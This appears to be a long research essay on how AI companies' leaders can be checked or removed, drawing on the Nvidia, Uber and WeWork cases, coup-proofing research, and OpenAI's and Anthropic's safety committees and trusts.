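Nvidia said that the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that reinstating Huang posed no security risk. It also said that discussions with Huang had satisfied the directors about his candour. The directors had forced him out over that question, and they settled it before their lawyers had finished investigating.

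No investor could have given the board those assurances. Directors who rehired Huang risked seeing prosecutors charge him a month later, and Trump said he had checked with the attorney general for that reason. Trump described assurances, not threats, but the government also decides which countries may buy Nvidia's chips, so directors could hardly treat his opinion like a shareholder's. Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, calls this kind of interference "Presidentialism", and The Business Times notes that it is most evident when chief executives can form close ties with the president.

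Trump has an obvious interest in taking credit, but The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* also treats him as decisive. Shareholders and thousands of employees had already spent days calling for Huang's return without success. Trump's support did not save Huang on 11 November, though as far as anyone has reported, he had pressed only Huang by then and not the directors. Trump also said that the fall in the shares had made the board "a lot easier to convince" than it would have been a week and a half earlier. Most likely, the falling price made the directors want a way to bring Huang back, and the government gave them one.

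The board also lacked a successor whom investors trusted. Kress was a candidate, but some people doubted she could match Huang's technical knowledge, according to *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang* (Scribner, 2026). Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chair, said publicly that Nvidia was too complicated for an outsider. Around 60 executives had reported directly to Huang, according to Bloomberg. That arrangement, whatever his reasons for it, left nobody below him with a view of the whole company.

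#### What the 33 percent jump measures

Scribner reports that Nvidia lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value from its peak. The opening price on 23 November implies that the shares had closed at about $124.50 the previous Friday, 48 percent below October's record of $239.24. If that fall erased $2.5 trillion, the company was still worth about $2.7 trillion, so the jump added roughly $900 billion. This is about 4,500 times the $200 million in Taylor's model, and directors may find it hard to give much weight to anything else when so much money is at stake.

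The $900 billion can't be read as the value of Huang's management, because investors learned three things at once that morning. Huang was back, the search for a successor was over, and the government said it had no evidence of unlawful conduct by him and saw no security risk. The government's statement reduced a danger to Nvidia that would have existed under Kress too. If the government had cleared the company and Kress had stayed, the shares might also have jumped.

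The jump recovered only about 36 percent of the fall from the peak. AI shares had been dropping before Huang resigned, partly because the Democrats' midterm victory raised fears of tougher regulation. On 12 November, when investors learned of his departure, the shares at first fell by a third as much as they later jumped. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some investors feared Nvidia's support for other AI companies might collapse without him, which may explain why the losses grew over the following days. Stanciuc adds that the shares lost some of their gains on Tuesday.

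#### What Nvidia adds to OpenAI

The Nvidia case is close to the comparison that the OpenAI case lacked. The directors were unanimous, the main allegations were public, the interim leader did not change sides, and the staff did not threaten to quit en masse. The directors still reversed their decision. A board may sometimes need to explain a dismissal well and choose a loyal interim leader, but these steps are not enough when the share price collapses and a president intervenes.

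The case has limits as a guide to AI companies. The dispute was about an affair, a possible intelligence risk and Huang's honesty about both, not whether Nvidia's products were dangerous. Directors who thought a chief executive was about to release a dangerous system might have held out longer. A private company also has no daily share price to frighten its board. Few executives have a president's personal support, and Tian points out that removals for misconduct have usually lasted, as Mark Hurd's did at Hewlett-Packard in 2010.

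Government favour can also be temporary, and Huang's patron leads only one part of the government. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes calls for the directors to resign. Three House committees planned to question Huang in December. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, promised to investigate both Huang and the administration, and his party takes control of Congress in January 2027.

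### Uber in 2017

Investors had forced Kalanick, who lobbied for Huang, out of his own job nine years earlier. By June 2017 Uber had been through months of scandal over sexual harassment, its treatment of regulators and a lawsuit over self-driving technology. Five investment firms then demanded that Kalanick resign immediately as chief executive. The New York Times reported that the firms held more than a quarter of Uber's shares and about 40 percent of the votes.

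They could not outvote him, because he and his allies held special shares with ten votes each. But partners from Benchmark, one of Uber's earliest backers, handed him the firms' letter in a Chicago hotel and were ready to make it public. He resigned within hours. He could probably have stayed chief executive for a while, but he would have had to run a company that lost billions of dollars a year while its largest backers publicly called for him to resign.

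More than 1,000 of Uber's roughly 14,000 employees, about 7 percent, then signed a petition to bring Kalanick back in some role. No other company had offered to hire them all. The investors ignored the petition.

It took a day to force Kalanick to resign, but he stayed on the board and kept a disputed right to fill three of its seats. Benchmark sued in August to cancel that right. In September he filled two of the seats without consulting the other directors. The dispute ended only when an investment by the Japanese company SoftBank closed in January 2018, seven months after he resigned. As part of the deal, Uber moved to one vote per share, so Kalanick and the other holders of special shares lost their extra votes. Benchmark dropped its lawsuit.

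### WeWork in 2019

Adam Neumann had even stronger legal protection at the office-rental company WeWork. His shares carried 20 votes each and gave him a majority, so he could have dismissed the directors. But WeWork was spending its cash quickly and planned to sell shares to the public. Banks had promised it a $6 billion loan if the sale raised at least $3 billion.

When investors read WeWork's filing in August 2019, they objected to its losses and to Neumann's private dealings with the company. SoftBank, the largest investor, had valued WeWork at $47 billion in January, and by September bankers were discussing a valuation less than a third of that. WeWork would get no loan unless it sold shares, and investors were reluctant to buy while Neumann was in charge. SoftBank and several directors pressed him to leave, and he stepped down on 24 September. Because investors could not force Neumann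 to give up control of the votes, they bought him out. He gave up that control and in October agreed to an exit package worth up to $1.7 billion.

### What separates these cases

| | Did investors think the company's value depended on the leader? | Could they act together? | Was a successor ready? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2026 | Mostly yes | They did not need to | An interim leader whom some doubted | Leader returned in 11 days |
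| Uber, 2017 | No, they thought he was damaging it | Yes, five firms signed one letter | No | Removal lasted |
| WeWork, 2019 | No, by September | Yes, mainly through SoftBank | Two executives took over together | Removal lasted |

Investors support or oppose a leader depending on how valuable they think the leader is. They can be wrong, but a board that disagrees has to hold out until results prove it right, and how long it can do that depends on the company's cash. Anthropic's directors would have more time than WeWork's did. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's filing listed $70.7 billion of computing payments due in the year after September 2026. The company had $131 billion, by Mowshowitz's account, so before counting its revenue and other costs, it could have made those payments without new money from investors.

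Coordination among investors matters more for removing a leader than for protecting one. Suppose a campaign to remove a chief executive costs $10 million and would add $200 million to a company's value. An investor with 2 percent would gain $4 million and has no reason to pay for it alone. Five firms that own 25 percent between them would gain $50 million and can easily share the cost. Nvidia's shareholders didn't need to coordinate, because each could sell independently and their separate sales pushed the price down. Scattered shareholders can therefore pressure a board into reinstating a leader more easily than they can organise to remove one.

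The evidence that a lasting removal requires a ready successor is weaker. Uber had nobody ready, and a committee of 14 executives ran it for about two months until Dara Khosrowshahi arrived from Expedia. The removal of its leader still lasted, probably because investors thought the business would do better under almost anyone else. A successor matters most when investors value the current leader highly, as they did at Nvidia, because the board then has to persuade them that somebody else can do the job. Three cases can't show how much each condition matters, especially when reporters remember the dramatic ones.

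### Whether investors ever act over safety

When investors remove a leader, it is usually over money or scandal. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman partly over safety. Investors had not chosen those directors, and they tried to undo the dismissal.

The closest case in AI involves Cruise, a self-driving car company that General Motors controlled. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging and suspended its permit for driverless cars, which stopped its driverless service in the state. Cruise was also losing more than $700 million a quarter. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, resigned on 19 November, and General Motors put its own general counsel in joint charge. Neither Vogt nor General Motors said that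 he had been told to leave, so outsiders can't be sure that an investor removed him.

Boeing followed a similar course after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Its board removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, nine months after the second crash and a week after Boeing announced that it would stop building the plane. In both companies the problem began with safety, but by the time the leader left, people had been hurt and regulators' actions were costing the company money.

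There seems to be no clear case of investors removing an AI company's leader over a danger that had not yet harmed anyone. A chief executive who skips a safety test costs investors nothing if no accident follows, and may earn them money by releasing a product sooner. Investors would have a reason to act earlier if a regulator could stop sales when a company skipped the test, because they would then lose money before anyone was harmed.

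## Whether safety committees, trusts and other counterweights work

Investors rarely act on a danger until it costs them money, so some AI companies have set up safety committees, trusts or research teams that should act sooner. Few of these counterweights to the chief executive have existed for long, and the best evidence on such counterweights comes from rulers who built new forces to resist their own armies.

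### What counterweights do for rulers

Erica De Bruin compiled records on security forces in 110 countries from more than 2,200 sources, including government documents, news stories and the memoirs of coup participants. De Bruin (2021) explains in *6+1 Questions* that many earlier studies looked only at rulers who had counterweights and stayed in power. Such studies can't show whether the counterweights kept those rulers in power, so she also included rulers who fell.

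She found that rulers with counterweights face no fewer coup attempts, but that those attempts are less likely to succeed, according to Hamilton College's summary of her 2018 article. The size of the army doesn't seem to explain this. The Strategy Bridge reports that military strength was only weakly related to the use of counterweights and to whether coups succeeded.

A ruler's yearly risk of losing power to a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. A new counterweight lowers the chance of success but, for a year, raises the chance of an attempt. To use invented figures, suppose a ruler faces a 10 percent chance of an attempt and half of attempts succeed, so the risk is 5 percent. A new guard cuts the success rate to 40 percent but angers the army, which raises the chance of an attempt to 15 percent for a year. The risk that year is 6 percent. If the army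 then gets used to the guard and the chance of an attempt falls back to 10 percent, the risk drops to 4 percent, so the guard helps only a ruler who survives the first year.

#### Why some soldiers resist

De Bruin concludes from sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, that counterweights work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. Plotters can't convincingly promise to leave a presidential guard alone, because it might later bring back the old ruler, so the guard has a reason to resist them. Separate forces can also make plotting harder, since their commanders rarely meet and would attract suspicion if they did, but this mattered much less.

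Her cases include Panama under Manuel Noriega. In October 1989 officers captured him at his own headquarters, but loyal units freed him within hours.

#### Why a new force can provoke a coup

Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's president, took a guard regiment out of the army's command and equipped it better than ordinary units. Army officers resented this and overthrew him in February 1966. Some of the guard fought back but surrendered the same day. Modibo Keita of Mali built up a popular militia and fell to a coup in 1968. By contrast, Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed in power.

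De Bruin's statistics partly match these four cases. New militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Ghana's guard is an exception, and the lack of a statistically significant effect may only mean that there were too few cases to detect one.

Coup attempts follow some types of new force more often than others, which gives some support to De Bruin's view that new forces provoke attempts. She cautions that threatened rulers may simply build more counterweights, but if fear of a coup explained the whole pattern, attempts should follow every type about equally often. The difference could still arise if frightened rulers prefer militias and spies.

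The army's likely anger also raises the question of how any dictator manages to set up a rival force. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* examines how a failed coup affects counterbalancing. Sudduth's account of purges would suggest that just after a failed coup is a good time to create a rival force, since the failure has exposed the plotters. But if rulers often create forces then, some later coup attempts may result from the dispute behind the first coup rather than from the new force.

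Other researchers have found different patterns. According to a review by Hwalmin Jin (2024), Tobias Böhmelt and Ulrich Pilster found a turning point at two equally strong military organisations, beyond which coups become more likely. Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* found that coups became rarer in the Middle East and North Africa between 1950 and 2013, but the risk that a given ruler would fall to one stayed constant, even in autocracies that had taken precautions. De Bruin's finding about success rates is therefore the most useful one for companies, but it isn't settled.

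### Four tests for a company

A company's safety committee has a harder job than a presidential guard because it has to restrain its leader rather than protect them. Committee members may put their own positions at risk by resisting a popular chief executive, whereas guards defend theirs by resisting a coup.

A company therefore has to deliberately make its counterweights independent, as a ruler's guard is independent of the army. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin says the "crucial thing" is that such forces report to the regime outside the military chain of command. This point and the research on how rulers choose, pay and monitor their forces suggest four questions to ask about any counterweight.

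| Question | Why a guard protects its ruler | What a company's counterweight needs |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The ruler picks relatives and allies | Members whom the chief executive did not choose |
| Who pays it? | The ruler pays well, and a successor might not | Money, staff and computing power that the chief executive can't cut |
| What does it learn without asking the leader? | It watches the army directly, without relying on the generals' reports | Its own access to employees, records and test results |
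| Who can abolish it? | Plotters who won would probably disband it | Protection from the chief executive and the chief executive's allies |

The four tests are inferred from evidence about armies, and there are too few companies to check them statistically. They also don't measure how much power a body has, so an independent committee that can only write reports could pass all four and still be unable to stop anything.

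Two of De Bruin's other findings may apply to AI companies. Guards don't deter coup attempts, and a committee that can block a release may not stop a chief executive from trying to push one through. New counterweights can also provoke the people they are supposed to resist. If this also happens in companies, a committee needs the most protection in its first year, when it has no allies or record to rely on.

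### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Sam Altman returned and within two weeks of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leaving. Altman sat on the committee until that September, when OpenAI put Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, in charge of it.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the committee in October 2025, as a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. Fried and Reiter describe the terms. The committee can veto the business's actions on safety and security, require changes to a model, or halt its release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On these matters, the business's directors must consider only the mission, and they can't be liable to shareholders for doing so. The attorneys general also count everything the committee does or decides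 as a safety and security issue, so the committee has considerable influence over the scope of its own power.

The committee does fairly well on appointments. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, and its chair must be a Foundation director who isn't on the business's board. But the other members can sit on both boards, and Altman is one of the eight Foundation directors Fried and Reiter list.

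The Foundation's financial stake is a weaker point, because a committee member who delays a profitable model also reduces what the Foundation can give away. The Foundation owned 26 percent of the business after the restructuring, and its directors decide which causes receive the proceeds. If a delay lowered OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the stake would lose $2.6 billion, which the directors might have spent on medical research. They gain nothing personally by allowing the release, but they may believe the money would do more good than the delay.

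The committee's access to information is hard to judge from outside. Kolter can attend the business's board meetings and get the safety information its directors get. But when OpenAI made the committee independent of Altman in 2024, the company said its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. A committee that depends on such briefings learns mainly what managers choose to tell it. It would be safer if the committee could question the testers directly and hire testers of its own.

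Few AI companies promise anything of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from practice in aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored zero on internal audit. The policies also left it unclear who had the final say or a veto over steps such as pausing development. The study covers only written policies, and a company may do more or less than its policy promises.

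The committee's greatest strength is that neither Altman nor the business's directors can lawfully abolish it on their own, because the attorneys general insisted that OpenAI keep it. It is less clear whether the committee has used its power to stop releases. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever done so, saying its proceedings were confidential. Even if OpenAI delays a model, outsiders would still need to know whether the committee insisted on the delay or Altman had already decided on it.

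#### Whether the attorneys general would enforce the terms

The attorneys general have changed OpenAI's plans once. In December 2024 the company proposed to make the nonprofit a large shareholder without control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, it decided to keep the nonprofit in control. The attorneys general then secured the committee's veto and the duty to put the mission first on safety.

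The two attorneys general can apparently intervene again if the Foundation keeps directors who act against the mission, or if the committee fails to do its job. Both are elected by voters and paid by their states, so Altman has no direct hold over either office. But Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, resources or political strength to police OpenAI well.

The 2025 negotiations are fairly weak evidence against this doubt, because OpenAI needed the attorneys general's approval then, and they could withhold it to get concessions. To stop a model's release next month, they would have to discover the problem, gather evidence and probably persuade a judge, and OpenAI could release the model in the meantime. They are better placed to protect the committee's existence than to correct its individual decisions.

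### Anthropic's trust in practice

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has existed since 2023, but most of its record is private. Anthropic chose the first five trustees. By January 2026 only one of them, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained, and the trust had three members, including the newly appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. By October, Cuéllar was no longer listed as a trustee. At least two early departures had little to do with Anthropic's conduct. Jason Matheny left to avoid conflicts with his work at the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano left for a government job. Still, this turnover leaves the trustees with less experience of the company than its chief executive, who has run it throughout.

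The trust has also been slow to use its main power. It was due to gain the right to elect a majority of the board in May 2027 or once Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first, and Anthropic raised the money years before that date. But the trust did not choose its first director, Jay Kreps, until May 2024, and it had still not replaced him months after he resigned.

Published lists differ on which directors the trust chose. Fried and Reiter count four in April 2026, including Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The list that the LessWrong writer loops compiled in October has Chris Liddell instead of her. Either the seats changed or one list is wrong. This matters because a director who helps run the company is much less likely to vote against its chief executive.

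Before Anthropic's public offering, the trust's directors could not decide every matter on their own, even with all four of their seats filled. Some matters required either the consent of a director chosen by investors or the votes of at least 61 percent of the directors, and four out of seven is only 57 percent. Anthropic listed these matters in an agreement it has not published, so it is unclear whether the limit was trivial or severe.

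Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic gives the trust a modest sum for expenses. The charter they examined in spring 2026 entitled the trust to five days' notice of certain major transactions. Part-time trustees could object in that time but could hardly investigate a merger.

A decision in February 2026 might have tested the trust. Anthropic had committed to pause work on a model it classed as dangerous, but decided it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a model at least as capable. Anthropic's safety policy had required its board to consult the trust about changes, but outsiders can't tell from that requirement whether the trustees resisted, agreed or got something in return. The lack of a public fight could mean that the trust has been effective in private, has had little to object to, or is weak.

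### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team had more expertise than most boards but almost no protection. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, with Sutskever and Leike in charge. The team aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured.

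The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI already had in 2023. If total capacity doubled every year, that amount would be 10 percent of the total after one year and 2.5 percent after three. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team didn't get even that much, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike also said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI disbanded it the same month, after both of the team's leaders resigned.

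The team was a research group with no right to block a release, so its fate doesn't show that a committee with a veto would fail. But it shows why the question of who funds a safety body should also cover who controls its computing power. OpenAI could weaken the team without cancelling its mission, because managers could approve its salaries and still give the chips to a product team.

Sutskever's board seat let the team reach the directors without going through Altman. After he lost the seat in November 2023, the people who controlled the team's resources could also dissolve it, and the team had no outside body to appeal to.

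### Whether mission guardians can do too much

The cases so far concern counterweights that may be too weak, but strong ones can also do harm. De Bruin found that coup attempts are more likely to turn into civil wars when an armed counterweight exists, because taking the palace does not immediately end the fight. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but an attempt in 1965 led to a civil war.

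Fried and Reiter similarly argue that a company's mission guardians may do too much, because nobody can dismiss them and no bonus can reward them for serving humanity well. In the worst case, which they call "double trouble", guardians hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. This is in addition to the usual complaint that guardians give in to investors, founders and staff who hold shares.

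They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out the chocolate maker Hershey, which a charitable trust controls, and the drug company Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls, because both bodies need the companies' profits to fund their charitable work.

#### Ben & Jerry's

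Nine of the eleven seats on Ben & Jerry's board were held by directors who chose their own successors. These directors had authority over the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever, the owner, appointed the chief executive and controlled operations. The two sides kept their disputes private for about twenty years. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

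In 2021 the directors wanted to end sales in the West Bank. Israeli law prevented the licensee from refusing to sell there while selling in Israel, so the brand could leave the West Bank only by leaving Israel too. The chief executive Unilever had appointed added a sentence to the announcement saying that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors publicly disowned that sentence. Unilever's 2022 deal then left the licensee better off, because he now owned the local business.

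The dispute clearly damaged Unilever. The states that sold its securities included New York, whose pension fund held $111 million of its shares. Fried and Reiter also point to a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value in July 2021. The fall is weaker evidence of damage from the dispute, because Unilever reported disappointing results that same week, and the headline of the news story they cite gives rising commodity prices as the cause. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

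Unilever moved Ben & Jerry's into a separate ice cream company in 2025. The new owner introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which forced out the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned when the owner asked them to sign its code of conduct. By January 2026 only the two directors appointed by the owner were left. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

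The guardians brought about the opposite of their aim, possibly because they had too little power. They could announce a withdrawal from Israel, but Unilever controlled the staff, money and contracts needed to carry it out. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their authority. The case doesn't show whether a counterweight would work better if its guardians were easier to remove or if they had enough power to carry out the few decisions that belong to them.

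#### The argument about OpenAI

Fried and Reiter see the same two problems in Altman's dismissal. The directors nearly destroyed the company, Altman came back, and safety-minded people including Sutskever and Mira Murati later left to start competitors. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe, and they doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused such a crisis.

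However, OpenAI had warned each investor in writing that they might lose everything and should view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The investors also ended up richer, since OpenAI's valuation had more than doubled by February 2024. The directors put the investors' money at risk and may just have been lucky not to lose it.

The larger disagreement is about who caused the damage. If the directors did, the case shows guardians doing too much. But the directors made one lawful decision, and the staff, investors and partner who opposed it put the company in danger. On that view, OpenAI's guardians were too weak to carry out a decision that was theirs to make. Both accounts are partly true, because a careful director should expect such reactions, but people who threaten to wreck a company are also responsible for the threat.

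Directors answerable to investors might well have avoided the crisis, but probably by never trying to dismiss Altman. That would be an improvement only if he should have stayed. Fried and Reiter also concede that the directors may have fired Altman for reasons other than safety, in which case the episode is weak evidence of the dangers of pursuing a mission too eagerly.

Three companies are also a very small sample. The two that failed were the two whose investors had no way to remove the guardians. If half of all companies with guardians like that eventually failed, two out of two would fail a quarter of the time by chance. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely. Their cases show that guardians can backfire, which a designer should take seriously, but not how often they do.

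#### Giving someone a way to remove the guardians

Fried and Reiter's preferred safeguard is a "kill switch", a rule that lets a large majority of investors remove the guardians. They think it would discourage guardians from behaving unreasonably, and that investors would rarely use it if humanity were really in danger. The second claim is the weakest step in their case, because people seldom agree beforehand that a danger is real, and investors have shown little willingness to act on one before it hurts anybody. Investors could sincerely decide that a guardian who delays a profitable model is being unreasonable.

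The argument also depends on who has the power to remove the guardians. When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, Anthropic's investors apparently still had it. If the founders and employees now hold that power, as Mowshowitz concludes, it protects the people most likely to side with the chief executive. A safer rule might require a second vote several months after the first, so that nobody could remove the guardians during a dispute over the leader.

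### The case for outside oversight

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley drew a different lesson from losing their seats. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had joined OpenAI's board hoping its unusual structure could work, but the experience had convinced them that companies can't reliably govern themselves when so much profit is at stake. They called on governments to regulate AI. They had an interest in blaming the structure instead of their own handling of the dismissal. But their conclusion doesn't depend on how well they handled it, because a check isn't reliable if it works only when directors make no mistakes under pressure.

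Fried and Reiter point out that if guardians at one company stop a dangerous but profitable project, a competitor without guardians can take it up, perhaps by hiring the same engineers. This also supports outside rules, because a rule that covers every company removes the competitor's advantage.

Some governments have started to turn companies' own promises into duties. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Companies can comply with parts of the European Union's AI Act by signing a code that requires similar policies. But a company that has promised only that it "may consider" a pause hardly breaks that promise by carrying on. The fine is also small for the largest developers, since a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about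 every ten minutes.

Outside oversight is much less dependable when a government sides with the leader, as President Trump did with Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The four tests also apply to regulators. A president may appoint a regulator's head, a legislature sets its budget, and the regulator may know only what companies report. If the president is a friend of the chief executive, a federal agency could protect the chief executive instead of restraining them.

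Several overseers who answer to different people reduce this risk. A chief executive who wins over the White House still has to deal with two state attorneys general and European regulators, whom an American president can't dismiss. Congress could weaken the states by overriding their AI laws, but the attorneys general also have power over OpenAI because a charity controls it. No charity controls Anthropic, so an attorney general who wanted to protect its trust would need another legal basis.

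## Preparing and carrying out a removal

Attorneys general and regulators may need months to act, but a fight over a leader can end in a weekend. Directors who want a dismissal to last therefore rely mostly on what they arranged beforehand, when the chief executive had little reason to object.

### Knowing who takes over

An empty post can be dangerous even if nobody forced the last holder out. In *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell used monarchs' natural deaths to isolate the effect of succession in 28 states over 800 years. They found that civil war became substantially more likely after these deaths. No faction had overthrown these monarchs, so the danger probably came from the vacancy itself.

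Monarchs were much safer under some methods of succession than others. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) compared 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and counted how many lost power to domestic rivals.

| Who inherited | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Depositions per 100 years of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 0.7 |
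| Whoever the elite elected | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 4.0 |
| Next brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 6.3 |

The last column follows from the two before it. Kokkonen and Sundell estimate that, allowing for changes over time, a monarch whose eldest son would inherit faced a 75 percent lower risk of being deposed at any given moment than an elected monarch. Kings who were already secure may have found it easier to impose inheritance by the eldest son, so Kokkonen and Sundell also compared different periods within the same states. In that comparison, with further controls, the risk was still 66 percent lower.

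They explain the pattern by what nobles and heirs expect. If nobody knows who comes next, nobles can't count on a reward for their loyalty after the king dies, so they prepare for a fight and may start it early. A known heir gives them someone to support. But an heir also gains from the king's early death, which political scientists call the crown-prince problem. A son some twenty years younger than the king can wait, but a brother of nearly the same age may never rule unless he acts. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons. That figure probably exaggerates the danger from brothers, because rebels who kill a king have good reason to pass over his son.

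Modern dictatorships show a similar pattern. "Countering Coups" (Frantz and Stein, 2017) found that dictators with succession rules face fewer coup attempts. Sharman's review of this research in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* (2023) gives two reasons. Members of the elite who know who will take over have less need to seize power before an ageing ruler dies, and plotters would have to defeat the successor as well as the ruler. Sharman doubts that the rules are the cause, though. He estimated coup risk in 103 countries, using about 2,400 yearly observations, and found that autocracies at high risk were less likely to have a vice president. If secure rulers are more likely to name successors, countries with successors will have fewer coups even if the successors do nothing to prevent them.

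The point about uncertainty is useful to a board, but the lower coup rate is not, because a dictator wants a successor who deters removal and a board wants one who helps the company survive it. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011), which covers 258 rulers since the Second World War, found that elites accepted the ruler's son when they had no experience of choosing a leader through a party. They seem to have preferred an heir they might not have picked to an open-ended struggle. OpenAI's staff had three chief executives between Friday and Monday, and it was easy for them to choose the one they knew.

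The successor also needs a following. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng 2021) finds that peaceful transitions were more common in African autocracies where the constitution named the vice president as successor, and argues that naming someone without a power base is ineffective. At an AI company, an executive whom no research team would follow lacks such a base. A chief executive worried about the crown-prince problem has a reason to propose such a person.

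Naming one strong successor creates disappointed rivals. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe fell after making it clear that his wife would succeed him, which left the other contender no peaceful route to power. Sharman recounts that Mexico's ruling party managed eleven peaceful handovers between 1934 and 2000, partly because each president kept three or four ministers in contention until late in the term. A board can do something similar by keeping a confidential list of two or three people, each of whom runs a large part of the company and briefs the directors regularly. The candidates will compete with each other to some extent, and one may resign when another gets the job. A chief executive can weaken this plan by moving people around, or by dividing the work so finely that nobody else sees the whole company. The second happened at Nvidia, whether or not Jensen Huang intended it.

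Directors can do all this without accusing anyone, because the company needs the same plan if the chief executive falls ill or dies. They can also rehearse it once a year.

### What else to settle in advance

#### Written grounds

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman for a lack of candour but never gave an example of it. A short list of grounds for removal, adopted before anyone was under suspicion, would have given them specific grounds to cite. Such a list might include releasing a model that the safety committee had halted, giving directors false information about a safety test, or punishing an employee for speaking to the board. Stock exchanges similarly decide in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out. People then don't have to argue about the threshold during a panic.

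The main risk of listing grounds for dismissal is that people may treat the list as complete. A leader who does something terrible that isn't on the list will say that it isn't a ground for dismissal. The board should therefore keep its general power to dismiss and describe the list as examples. It should also keep the list separate from the definition of "cause" in the chief executive's contract, which usually determines how much severance the company owes rather than whether the dismissal is valid.

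A successful leader can weaken the grounds for removal without rewriting them. If directors overlook one breach because the company had a good year, the next one looks like accepted practice. Recording each exception, with the reason and the names of those who agreed, makes it harder to weaken the grounds unnoticed.

#### Lawyers and access to staff

The case against Altman relied heavily on one executive's screenshots, and nobody checked it. A company's general counsel normally reports to the chief executive, so they can hardly investigate that person in secret. A board needs a law firm that it chose, that does no work for management, and that it can pay without asking anyone.

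The board also needs to talk to employees often enough that these conversations don't arouse suspicion. If directors speak to twenty managers every year without the chief executive present, five more interviews in a bad month will not stand out. This reduces the trade-off between secrecy and support, because directors can check a complaint without revealing that they have received one.

Managers will dislike letting staff talk directly to directors, sometimes with good reason. An engineer who lost an argument about priorities can take it to a director, who may not know enough to see that the manager was right. Directors should listen for facts about safety and honesty, and leave the rest to the people running the company. A leader who wants to close the channel will seldom forbid it, since that would look bad. Asking staff to report any contact with a director, or offering to sit in to help,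 works nearly as well. The board can prohibit both in advance.

#### Shares and share sales

Employees fight a dismissal harder when it would wreck a share sale. In the earlier example with invented figures, an OpenAI employee's shares were worth $1 million if Altman returned and $200,000 if he didn't. If a buyer had already promised to pay at least $700,000 whoever was in charge, the dismissal would cost the employee $300,000 instead of $800,000. A signature that raised the chance of Altman's return by half a percentage point would then be worth $1,500 instead of $4,000. With Microsoft's job offer, signing had an expected cost of $2,000, so the employee would expect to lose $500 by signing instead of gaining $2,000.

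The buyer will pay less for the shares in return for such a promise. If there is a 5 percent chance of a dismissal before the sale closes, and a dismissal would cost the buyer $500,000 for every $1 million of shares, the promise costs the buyer $25,000 on average (0.05 × $500,000). Employees might therefore get a price about 2.5 percent lower. Many would probably accept that, but an investor who mainly believes in the founder may refuse to make the promise at any price.

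This works only for private companies. Once a company is listed, its share price changes daily, and nobody will guarantee employees a minimum price for long. Nvidia or Anthropic could still pay staff more in cash and let them sell regularly, so that fewer of them have most of their wealth in company shares when a dispute begins.

A chief executive can undo the arrangement through contract terms, such as awards that vest immediately if a named person leaves. A term that gives discretion over who may take part in a share sale has the same effect, as OpenAI's former employees discovered. The full board should approve both kinds of term.

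#### Partners' job offers

Microsoft's promise of jobs for all OpenAI staff made their threat to quit believable. A partnership contract could bar the partner from offering jobs to the company's staff as a group for, say, ninety days after a change of chief executive, and require it to keep supplying computing power during that time.

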